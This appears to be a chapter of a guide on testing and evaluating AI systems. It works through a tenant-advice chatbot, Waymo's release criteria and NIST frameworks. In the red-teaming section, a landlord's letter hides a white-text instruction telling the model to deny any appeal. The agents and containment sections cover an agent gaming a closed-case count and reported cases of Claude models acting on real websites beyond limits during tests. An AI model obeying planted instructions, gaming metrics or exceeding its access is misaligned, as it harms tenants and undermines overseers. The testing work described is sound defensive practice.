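In the second test, at least one of the two replies must be wrong, because the floor makes no difference to the notice period. The tester can conclude this without knowing the correct period. For the third test, the tester must also know that the leaflets set different periods for weekly and yearly tenants. This test is useful because a chatbot that gave everyone the same reply would pass the first two. All three tests can miss a consistent error. If the chatbot always used an outdated leaflet with notice periods that have since changed, every relation would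 hold, but every answer could still be wrong.

The main advantage of metamorphic testing is scale. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that testers can generate huge numbers of cases without checking them by hand. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 earlier papers. They tried 36 of them on three language models and four tasks, including answering questions from a supplied text. The relation being tested did not hold in 18% of about 561,000 tests, and failure rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

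The researchers examined 967 failures by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults in the model. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the question too much or too little. For example, one artificial misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases, the software that compared replies treated two answers as different when only their wording differed.

The datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also check what metamorphic testing missed. In about 27% of tests the source answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10% the source answer was wrong and the relation failed. The method therefore caught only about a quarter of the wrong source answers. In another 11% of tests the source answer was right but the relation failed, which suggests an error in the follow-up answer that checking only the source answer would have missed.

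The team also reran the roughly 99,000 failed tests, for a total of ten runs each. About 28% failed every time and 62% failed in at least six runs. Cho and colleagues conclude that inconsistent output is not a major concern. The other 38% is still a nuisance for testers, because a test that found a real failure will often pass on a single rerun.

The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The false alarms are more likely to persist, because many came from errors in changing and comparing texts, though better models should make fewer of these errors. Metamorphic testing of language models is also not yet routine. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the researchers' open-source tool, calls it "unexpectedly underexplored". For the advice service, a sensible use is to run thousands of cheap metamorphic tests and give the failures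 to a lawyer, who can write correct answers for the questions that seem to cause trouble.

### Counting combinations

Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together. Suppose the chatbot runs on phones and computers, in English and Welsh, and accepts typed questions and uploaded letters. That makes eight combinations. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of values with fewer than eight tests.

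| Test | Device | Language | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone | English | Typed question |
| 2 | Phone | Welsh | Uploaded letter |
| 3 | Computer | English | Uploaded letter |
| 4 | Computer | Welsh | Typed question |

There are three ways to choose two of the three settings, and each choice has four pairs of values, so the tests have to cover 12 pairs. Each test covers three pairs, so at least four tests are needed, and these four cover every pair exactly once. They would find a fault that affects all uploaded letters in Welsh. They would miss one that affects only English letters uploaded from a phone, because no test combines those three values.

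Testing combinations of only a few settings at a time takes fewer tests than testing every combination of all the settings, and the savings grow quickly as settings are added. In *Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn gives the example of a system with 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion possible settings. Covering every on-off combination of any three switches takes only 33 tests, and covering every combination of any four takes 85. Settings with many possible values require more tests, since the number of tests grows roughly with vᵗ × log n, where n is the number of settings, v is the number of values each can take and t is the number of settings combined.

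Records of real failures support testing only small combinations of factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures its researchers studied, and that nearly all involved no more than six. Testing every pair is therefore not always enough. In several studies, testing all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

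This evidence is strongest for settings with a short list of values. A tenant's message can vary in endless ways, and an odd phrase might change the reply even if every listed factor stays the same. The team can choose a few message features that seem important, such as length and the number of problems raised, but it cannot be sure it has chosen the right ones. Repeated runs add to the total, so testing four configurations on 50 questions, with five runs per question, takes 1,000 runs. Because the total grows this way, the Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to automate as much as practicable.

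### Function, human control and records

Functional tests check whether the chatbot does its basic job. Suppose the chatbot gets 85 of 100 questions right, and the saved passages show that the search missed the relevant leaflet in 12 of the 15 failures. A better model would probably not help much until the search improves. Under Criterion 96, functional testing includes fairness, so the team should also reword the same questions as tenants who write little English would put them, and compare the results.

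Criterion 97 covers human control. For the chatbot, the tests check that a tenant can reach an adviser and that the chatbot stops replying once the adviser takes over. Boban recommends testing a system outside the limits it was built for to see whether it hands the case to a person. These tests can reveal faults in the handover, such as a button that works but sends messages to an inbox nobody reads.

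If advisers are supposed to review replies before tenants see them, their reviewing needs testing too. The team can plant 20 wrong replies among 200 and count how many the advisers catch. If they catch only 12, the review stops about 60% of errors, and a risk assessment that assumes it stops nearly all of them is wrong. Boban warns that staff who rely on AI may gradually lose the skills they need to oversee it, so a good result at launch may not last.

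The Digital Transformation Agency also requires tests of explainability, calibration and logging. Explainability tests check whether the intended audience can understand the output. Calibration tests cover adjustable settings and operating conditions, which matter most for equipment such as cameras and sensors. The chatbot has a comparable setting for how closely a passage must match a question. If the setting runs from 0 to 1 and somebody enters 7, the system should reject the value and explain why.

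To check the logs, a tester changes the system prompt and deliberately causes a harmless error. The log should record the error, as well as who changed the prompt, when, and on which version. A second tester can then try to work out from the log alone why a tenant received a certain reply, as someone would have to do if a tenant complained.

### Load, faults and attacks

A chatbot that answers one tester quickly may slow down or fail when hundreds of tenants use it at once. Boban gives the example of a system that handles 50 requests per second with an error rate below 5%, an average response time of 850 milliseconds, and 95% of responses arriving within 1.3 seconds. At that speed, an error rate just under 5% could still mean nearly 150 failed requests a minute. The content of the replies also matters in a load test, because a badly designed system might send replies unchecked if its filter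 becomes too slow under heavy use.

In fault injection, the team breaks something on purpose. It might disconnect the search server and then ask the chatbot about eviction. The chatbot should reply that it cannot find the guidance and offer an adviser, but without any passages the model might answer from its training data. This failure is dangerous because the reply may look normal. Criterion 102 also covers incorrect and harmful inputs, such as a damaged file or an abusive message. Criterion 103 requires stress tests over a long period and under extreme conditions. For instance, a very long conversation could reveal that the chatbot no longer takes account of a fact the tenant gave at the start.

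In an adversarial, or red-team, test of the chatbot, a tester could play a landlord who writes a letter and, in white text on a white background, instructs the model to tell the tenant that no appeal is possible. The tenant would not see the instruction, but the model would receive it when the tenant uploaded the letter. An attacker might also tamper with the leaflets, or with the model's training data before the advice service buys the model.

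The Australian standard recommends adversarial testing in Criterion 104 but does not require it. Criterion 107 requires a search for well-known vulnerabilities, but this may not reveal an attack specific to one chatbot. An agency could therefore meet every required criterion without using a red team, which would be a poor decision for a chatbot that accepts documents from strangers.

Two further requirements, Criteria 105 and 106, cover compliance with laws, policies and coding standards. The agency notes that conventional code analysis tools are limited when applied to AI models.

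### Regression and back-to-back tests

Regression tests have to cover more than the part that changed. If the team adds a leaflet about pets, the chatbot might start to answer a question about deposits wrongly because the search now finds a passage about pet deposits. Criterion 109 suggests back-to-back testing, in which two versions process the same historical data. The team can replay last year's questions through both versions of the chatbot and review the replies that differ. It should change one part at a time where possible. If it introduces a new model and new leaflets together, it will be hard to tell which one caused a difference.

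The team should also compare fairness and other important metrics between the versions. When few correct answers are available, Cho and colleagues suggest checking whether the rate of metamorphic failures rises significantly after a change. Because both versions are given the same tests, false alarms caused by badly altered questions should affect them about equally.

### Acceptance by users and operations staff

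User acceptance tests show whether people can use the system for its real purpose. Criterion 108 requires a diverse group of users to work through realistic scenarios in their own settings. For the chatbot, the group should include advisers as well as tenants, and some people who use screen readers or have dyslexia.

In Boban's example of such a test, 90% of users complete the task without errors and their average satisfaction is 4.2 out of 5. Satisfaction is weak evidence on its own, because a tenant may be happy with a clear, friendly answer that is wrong. A better test is to ask tenants what they would do next and by what date. If the reply was correct but a third of them name the wrong date, the chatbot has a defect that evaluators would have missed by only marking its answers.

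Operational acceptance tests check whether the organisation can run the system safely. In Boban's framework, they cover alerts, incident response, backup systems, access rights and audit logs. For AI systems, they also cover manual override, emergency shutdown and the ability to reverse decisions. Staff should be able to measure how often people override the system. Boban notes that a high override rate may indicate poor performance or a lack of trust. A rate near zero may mean that nobody is checking.

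Mean time to shutdown is the average time between starting a shutdown and fully disabling the AI system. Suppose five drills take 2, 3, 2, 4 and 39 minutes. The mean is 10 minutes, which isn't close to any of them. The 39-minute drill is worth investigating, as the only person with the password may have been unavailable. If the chatbot handles 120 conversations an hour, 78 more tenants could receive bad advice during those 39 minutes.

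The measure also leaves out the time before anyone starts the shutdown. If a fault appears on Saturday night and staff notice it on Monday morning, the faulty system runs for more than a day, even if the shutdown itself takes two minutes. In at least one drill, the team should therefore plant a fault outside office hours and measure the time until the system is off. The team also has to check what happens afterwards, for example whether the telephone line can handle the extra calls.

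Returning to the last stable version is sometimes better than shutting the system down. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends having a way to do this automatically for critical failures defined in advance, and letting a person decide for other failures. The team should practise this too, because the old version may not work with data that the new one has changed.

### Agents that act through tools

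Suppose the advice service now lets the chatbot book appointments and send letters to landlords. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions. Broadly, testers assume that they can specify how a system may behave, that the system stays the same, that they can learn about the whole by testing its parts, and that people can supervise it. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. The paper is about military systems, but much of its argument applies to a housing adviser.

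Testers have to judge an agent's whole sequence of actions, which Richard and colleagues call a trajectory. The end result can be easier to check than a written answer, because a program can check the calendar for exactly one appointment at the right time. But the agent might have opened another tenant's file while making the appointment. The testers therefore need rules for the steps as well as the result, and a record of every tool the agent used.

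Mistakes can also build up, since each step depends on earlier ones. Fault injection is particularly useful for revealing them. For example, if the booking tool makes an appointment but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again will book a second one. Shutdown tests also have to cover unfinished work, such as a letter the agent has sent but not yet recorded.

An agent with a memory is harder to freeze at one version because, as Richard and colleagues point out, it can change even if nobody updates it. The advice service could run its tests once with an empty memory and again after several weeks of simulated use. It could also plant a false statement in an early conversation and check whether the statement affects later advice. The list of permitted tools belongs in the frozen version, so adding a tool should trigger new tests.

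Agents can also meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose. Boban's example is a cleaning robot that exploits its scoring system by staying near its charger instead of cleaning. An advice agent that gets credit for closed cases might close them before anyone has solved the tenant's problem, and a test that counts only closed cases would give that agent a high score.

Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not support broad claims about how such systems behave, although narrower claims may become possible as methods improve. For example, the service might be able to show that its agent can send letters only from approved templates. A program outside the model can enforce that rule, and testers can try to break it.

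### Keeping the test environment contained

Testing an agent can cause harm. If the test environment is connected to the real email system, a complaint from a made-up tenant could reach a real landlord. Fault injection and adversarial tests increase the danger because they are meant to provoke bad behaviour.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic found that the impact was minimal. The company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

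The test environment should be realistic, but a contained environment cannot match the live one in every respect. The usual compromise is to keep the system under test unchanged and replace the systems and people it deals with. The advice service can be tested with an email server that stores letters without delivering them, a copy of the calendar and invented tenants. If the agent needs the web, it can use saved copies of the relevant sites. Its passwords should not work on any live system, in case it gets out of the test environment.

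The team also has to test the containment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet. Before the first test, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm the attempt fails. During testing, the team should monitor outgoing traffic and stop the tests if any appears. When a supplier or outside tester is involved, the test plan should name the person responsible for these checks, so that neither side assumes the other has done them.

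## Combining benchmark results with system tests

At the end of testing, the advice service has two sets of results for its chatbot. The benchmark run shows how often the model answers housing questions correctly, and the formal tests show how the complete chatbot behaves. If the results conflict, the service has to find out why before it relies on either set.

### What each kind of evidence can show

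A benchmark scores every task by the same rule, so evaluators can use it to estimate a rate with a margin of error, rank two models, or compare a model with people. System tests rarely support such comparisons, because another supplier's chatbot has different filters, search software and alerts. They check specific details that a benchmark leaves out, such as whether an alert reaches an adviser.

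*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) explains why a model's high leaderboard rank reveals little about a product built on it. The model may still fail once a team adds its own data, guardrails or search software, or once conversations run to several turns. The risks also take a different form in a product. A model that invents facts might get a historical date wrong on a benchmark, but in a customer service chatbot it could invent a refund policy. An agent might pay the wrong refund, or report a payment it never made. To catch a false report, testers have to compare the agent's account with its actions, which they cannot do with a question-and-answer benchmark.

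The institute suggests two ways to set pass marks when no universal standard exists. Evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and require a fix and a retest if even one appears. They can also compare the system with its earlier versions, with people or with similar systems. The first approach suits system tests and the second suits benchmarks. Evaluators still need enough test runs to rely on a rule that allows no failures.

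### Four combinations of good and bad results

| Benchmark | System tests | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The chatbot works on the kinds of case tested | Whether both sets of tests share a mistake |
| Good | Bad | A fault in the parts around the model, or a benchmark unlike real use | Each component on its own |
| Bad | Good | The other parts make up for a weak model, or the system tests are too easy | Harder cases from real enquiries |
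| Bad | Bad | The model lacks the ability, or both tests use the same wrong answers | The answer key, then another model |

Two good results are most convincing when the tests would miss faults for different reasons. Suppose each set of tests has a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. If the misses are independent, the chance that both sets miss it is 1%. If the same lawyer wrote both answer keys from the same outdated leaflet, that chance is close to 10%, and the second set adds almost no evidence.

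When benchmark results are good but system test results are bad, the Singapore institute recommends testing components separately and reading the logs. If an agent leaks personal data, for example, the team needs to know whether the leak happens during a tool call or in the written reply, because the fixes differ. For the chatbot, the saved passages show whether the search caused the failure. If the model fails even with the right passages, the benchmark questions were probably easier than the tenants' questions, or the model had already been trained on them.

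A bad benchmark result can be harmless if the system tests go well. A model that scores badly on recall of housing law may still do well when the search supplies the law, in which case the benchmark measures something the chatbot does not need. But the chatbot then depends heavily on its search, so the team should look closely at what happens when the search fails. The team should also question its own test cases, because people who write cases from a list of requirements tend to write clear, complete messages, while tenants' messages are often unclear or incomplete.

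If the benchmark and system test results are both bad, the model seems the likely cause, but reading 20 of the failures first takes little time and may reveal an error in the answer key.

Different groups of cases can also fall in different rows of the table. The chatbot might do well on both tests in English but fail the system tests in Welsh.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo combines benchmark comparisons with system tests each time it approves a new version of its driverless taxis. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025), written by Waymo employees, sets out the company's twelve criteria. The title refers to the car industry's usual definition of safety, which accepts that some risk will always remain.

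| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Main basis for the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards in the vehicle, its driving and its operation | Completed analyses and verified safety requirements |
| Cybersecurity | Possible attacks and the harm they could do | Risk assessment |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its checks | Requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangers that other road users create | Comparison with a model of human behaviour |
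| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Comparison with human collision rates |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules | Requirements and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Judgement, informed by the other criteria |
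| High severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury | Coverage, predicted performance and judgement |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, rated by the worst plausible harm | Resolution of every bug in scope |
| Risk management | Risks that remain after mitigation | Review of each risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | New problems in cars already on the road | Monitoring and judgement |

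Only two criteria, collision avoidance testing and the predicted collision rate, are mainly comparisons with human driving. In collision avoidance testing, each scenario counts for or against the software depending on whether the software does better or worse than a reference such as the attentive-driver model, and each group of scenarios has its own minimum score. The predicted collision rate is based on real and simulated collisions and near misses. Waymo compares it with a human rate adjusted to similar conditions and with the rates of its own earlier releases.

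Verification is closer to ordinary system testing. Specialists write requirements for the vehicle, its driving and its operation, and attach measurable checks to each one. If a requirement has not passed, the team assesses the resulting risk. Any risk above "very low" goes into the risk management process. For traffic law, Waymo first turns the rules into testable requirements, then sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios and target rates for the most important behaviours on the road.

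Judgement matters most where data is limited. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo's specialists review notable events from all the other criteria. For severe injuries, they also judge how many dangerous situations they have yet to discover, partly from how often new ones turn up. If testers found 30 new kinds of danger in one period and 2 in the next, they might reasonably conclude that few remain, but only for the kinds of road the cars had driven on.

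### From twelve reports to one decision

Waymo reads the twelve results side by side, an approach it calls "signal-based evaluation", because Favarò and colleagues see no way at present to express risks from such different sources as one number. No criterion formally outranks the others. A single failed indicator seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk, although Waymo has blocked releases or restricted cars already in service because of single events.

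Three levels of staff at Waymo take part in the release decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes its targets and reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the release and the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each evaluation. Any individual risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "escalated issue", with its own review, approval and deadline.

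Approval also settles how Waymo will deploy the release. The Safety Board can exclude certain roads or weather conditions, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide the miles between cities. Suppose the predicted rate of serious crashes is 0.2 per million miles, but the true rate could be as high as 0.6. A cap of 5 million miles limits the expected number of serious crashes to one, or three at the higher rate. The cap limits the harm while Waymo finds out whether its prediction was right, though it doesn't make any single trip safer.

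A clear weakness of the process is that no criterion must always be met, so senior staff can outweigh a bad result with good ones. Outsiders also cannot judge how strict the targets are, because the paper leaves them out. Setting the targets in advance helps, as does having a separate team document and challenge the process. Waymo could keep its overall judgement and still name a few failures that block any release, as the Singapore institute recommends.

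### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes on-road crash data as the check on the company's predictions. By that measure, the process has worked well. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

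How far to trust such figures depends largely on whether the human drivers are comparable. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine an earlier Waymo study of 7.14 million miles. They consider a rate per mile much stronger evidence than a count of crashes, but the comparison is valid only if the human drivers faced similar places, roads and conditions. They also want transparent methods and, where feasible, independent replication, because Waymo has the fullest data and an interest in the result. They add that showing a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles, a scale that Waymo's fleet has now reached.

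Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Five happened on 19 April, and the company's Field Safety Committee began its review the next day. More cars entered construction zones on 18 May. Waymo took its cars off freeways and in June recalled 3,871 driving systems. The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), attributes the problem to the software wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), Waymo began to update the software on 16 June and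 resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The incursions continued in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, or about two a week. None involved a collision or injury. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) describes three cars that entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that seemed to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had recurred after the corrective action that followed the May incidents.

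Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It had allowed freeway driving in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 20 November the company announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. Waymo had already corrected the software that let cars move off when police hand signals required them to stay stopped. At the end of November it was still working on a final remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

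The autumn incidents add nothing to Waymo's crash count, because no car hit anything. A fleet can therefore have an excellent crash record while some of its cars drive into places where people are repairing the road. In effect, the fleet has a good benchmark result but failed a system test, with the failure found on public roads instead of in a test environment. The incidents support Favarò and colleagues' argument that a safety assessment needs both overall rates and tests of specific behaviour. Among the twelve criteria, those on requirements, traffic rules and severe injuries seem more likely than a comparison of collision rates to expose this fault.

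These events show that the checks before Waymo returned to freeways did not prevent further incursions, but they don't show how the June software scored on any criterion. The tests may have left out the situations that arose in the autumn, in which case Waymo would need new scenarios. Waymo may instead have accepted a low rate of incursions predicted by the tests, in which case it would need a stricter target. If the later incidents had a different cause, it would need to search more widely for hazards.

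Favarò and colleagues list restricting where the cars drive as one of the controls, and Waymo has used it for other faults. On faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Such limits work only if somebody applies them in time. In April the company's own committee restricted freeway driving, but in November California acted before Waymo's nationwide pause.

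### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

Few organisations can run twelve methods and assign an owner to each. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a more general approach. NIST announced it as a draft on 7 August, with comments open until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Organisations use the framework to build an assessment around their own objectives rather than follow a prescribed list of tests.

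Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages: "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". The advice service might start from the objective that tenants act before their deadlines. It would then decide what to measure and build the tests, run them, and interpret the results together. In NIST's vocabulary, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the advice service, an Event might be a pilot with tenants, a Tool a questionnaire, and a Block whether tenants understand their deadline.

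The draft also warns that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). If the service rewarded its supplier for benchmark accuracy alone, the supplier might improve the score without improving the advice. According to Marks, a risk consultant, NIST recommends several complementary evaluations and values testing in real conditions. Marks would also ask what the organisation did not test, a useful question for any approver who receives a supplier's report.

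This flexibility makes results hard to compare. Two suppliers could each complete a TEVV-Athlon with entirely different tests, so a buyer would learn little from knowing that both had completed one.

### Measurement trees in the ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA programme, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, has tried a more mathematical way to combine results. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, call it a measurement tree. The individual results are at the bottom, and each point above them summarises the points directly below. The designers' choice of how to summarise can change the overall score. Suppose one pair of risk scores is 1 and 3, and another is 2 and 2. Taking the mean at every level gives an overall score of 2, while taking the maximum gives 3.

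NIST (2025) published pilot results for three applications, which were a trip planner, a meal planner and one that discusses television series without spoilers. Each went through scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing by ordinary users. Experts annotated the conversations, and the human testers also answered questionnaires. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. The overall score is the maximum of the three test results. The last row gives their mean, to show how much the choice between maximum and mean matters.

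| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

The columns show different applications doing different tasks, so NIST does not rank them. In the meal planner's column, the scripted test and the field test gave very different results. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations: users may have missed problems that the experts noticed, the model may respond poorly to single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble how people plan meals. The script had only eight prompts, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The high score came from small samples, but it alone determined the overall result.

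Taking the maximum at the top level is cautious, but averaging at lower levels can still hide a severe result. In field testing, the experts gave the travel planner 7.41 for superfluous information. Averaging this with milder results brought its field test score down to 2.36, and its overall score is 2.88. Wordy travel advice does little harm, but the same averaging would have hidden a serious danger if the 7.41 had been for recipes that ignored an allergy.

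A tree at least keeps the lower scores visible, and its comparison rule makes a false ranking less likely. If two trees have the same structure and summary rules, one system ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every point and better at one or more. If the first chatbot is better at answering questions and the second is better at alerting advisers, neither ranks above the other.

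Greenberg and colleagues have yet to build uncertainty into the method. In the pilot, NIST matched the questionnaire and annotation items to the quality it wanted to measure only after testing ended. That is reasonable in research, but a team deciding on deployment should do the matching before testing, just as it sets its pass marks in advance. NIST suggests doing the matching at the design stage in future.

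### Single scores, scorecards and safety cases

A single score is easy to understand and to compare with a pass mark. The usual objection is that strong results can offset dangerous ones. Suppose the advice service weights accuracy at 50%, user satisfaction at 30% and alerts for urgent court hearings at 20%. A chatbot with results of 94%, 90% and 60% would score 86 and meet a pass mark of 85, even though it misses 40% of urgent hearings. If the next version gained five points on satisfaction and lost seven on alerts, its total would rise slightly.

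A single score can be combined with a separate minimum for each result. This solves the problem, but sign-off then depends mostly on the minimums. The total is more useful for tracking progress during development. Waymo has a comparable set of figures in its "hillclimbing report", which shows whether each software change improves performance. The Safety Board receives this report as extra information alongside the formal criteria.

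A scorecard, like the one in Boban's example, keeps the results separate, so an approver can see both the missed alerts and the high accuracy. But without a rule for interpreting the scorecard, the approver can excuse any failure, especially a single one among 19 passes. The best answer is to decide before testing which rows must pass for sign-off, and to require a written reason for accepting a failure in any other row. Approvers can then still use their judgement when a minor test fails for an understandable reason.

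A safety case tries to explain why the combined results should persuade anyone that the system is safe, which neither format does. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) uses the definition in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which calls a safety case "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The writer of a safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each.

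For the chatbot, one claim might be that if a tenant mentions a hearing tomorrow, an adviser will contact them the same day. Three things have to go right for that to happen.

| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the urgent message | Benchmark of 600 messages | 588 recognised (98%) |
| The alert reaches the adviser's screen | System test with 200 alerts | 200 arrived (100%) |
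| The adviser replies the same day | 20 unannounced drills | 17 replies (85%) |

If the steps are independent, the whole chain works about 83% of the time (0.98 × 1.00 × 0.85). The benchmark and system test results are excellent, so most of the remaining risk is that advisers won't reply to urgent messages. The evidence is also weakest for this step, because 17 replies in 20 drills are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 64% to 95%. A rota for urgent messages might help these tenants more than a better model, which would make little difference.

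The main objection to safety cases, which Favarò and colleagues attribute to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, is confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and may write the argument after everyone has decided. Waymo responds by publishing its approach and keeping the people who write the case separate from those who run the tests. An additional internal reviewer checks the case for bias, and the writers look for facts that would defeat their argument.

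These are sensible precautions, but everyone involved works for the company, and publishing a method does not let outsiders check the results. An outside reviewer with access to the failed tests would be a stronger safeguard. Safety cases also take a lot of work, so an organisation as small as the advice service could use a scorecard with a few blocking rows for most of its results and write the full argument only for the worst harms, such as a missed hearing or a lost home.

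## Changing the risk mitigation plan in light of the results

A team writes its first risk mitigation plan before it has any test results, so the plan's estimates are partly guesses. When the system fails a test, the team records the failure, finds the cause and re-estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm. It then chooses a mitigation measure, tests it and restates the residual risk.

### A benefits assistant that fails its test

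In this invented example, a government agency built an assistant that answers claimants' questions about benefits. Before testing, the agency decided that no more than 2% of answers could be harmful, meaning that a claimant who followed the answer would lose money or run up a debt. In a formal test of 1,000 questions, specialists judged 30 answers (3%) harmful. The Wilson interval is 2.1% to 4.3%, entirely above the limit, so the assistant clearly failed.

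The team already has a full record of each test run. For each failure, it adds the harm the answer could do and the corresponding risk in the plan. Sorting the failures by topic reveals a pattern.

| Topic | Questions | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 150 | 24 | 16% |
| All other topics | 850 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

If the harmful answers had been spread evenly, self-employment would have had four or five of them. It had 24, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

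This pattern shows where the assistant fails but not why. To find the cause, the team reruns each of the 24 questions several times, supplying the correct guidance by hand. Seventeen answers become correct, so the search had been finding the wrong page for those questions, usually the one for employees. The other seven stay harmful because the model misapplies the correct guidance, for example by treating a year's profit as a month's. Repairing the search alone would leave those seven errors in place.

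NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, and test results can change both. The agency had guessed that 1% of answers would be harmful. It expects 4,000 questions a week, so a rate of 3% would mean 120 harmful answers a week instead of 40. The plan had also assumed that a bad answer would only delay a claim. But several of the 24 answers told claimants that they did not have to report irregular income, and someone who follows that advice could be overpaid for months and then have to repay the money. The severity rating would therefore have to rise even if only 1% of answers were harmful.

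### Choosing a measure

The agency has six main options.

| Measure | What the agency would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Improve the search for self-employment guidance | The seven errors that the search did not cause |
| Filter | Block answers with income figures that are not in the guidance | Wrong answers without figures |
| Human review | Have staff check drafts on self-employment | Errors that staff miss |
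| Narrower use | Send self-employment questions to staff to answer | Questions sent to the wrong place, and mistakes by staff |
| Closer monitoring | Check a sample of answers every week | Harm done before anyone notices |
| No deployment | Keep the present service | The present service's errors and delays |

Even a perfect repair of the search would leave 13 harmful answers in 1,000. The interval around that rate would run from 0.8% to 2.2%, so the result would not show that the true rate is below 2%. Human review would bring the whole interval below 2% only if staff caught at least 19 of the 24 harmful drafts on self-employment. Monitoring alone would protect few claimants, because specialists who checked 200 of the 4,000 weekly answers would see only about 6 of the 120 harmful ones.

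Sending self-employment questions to staff leaves 6 harmful answers in 850, or 0.7%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 1.5%. The agency chooses this measure because it is quick to introduce, and continues to work on the search. Refusing to deploy would be better only if the present service did less harm than the restricted assistant. The agency can judge this if it has measured the present service as a baseline.

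### Testing the measure on fresh cases

The agency got the 0.7% from the same test it used to decide which questions to remove. Any system's score improves if its owner leaves out the topics it did worst on. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 3% on each of 20 topics, and a test has 50 questions on each. By chance, the system will do worse on some topics than on others. Dropping the three worst would remove about 10 of the 30 expected errors and lower the measured error rate to about 2.3%, although the system would be no better.

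Chance cannot explain most of the benefits assistant's errors on self-employment, but it may have slightly raised the assistant's score on the remaining 850 questions. The team may also have tried several other ways of dividing the questions before it found this one. The agency therefore needs to test the assistant on new questions, and it should set the rule for dividing them before anyone sees the answers. The original 1,000 questions are still useful as regression tests.

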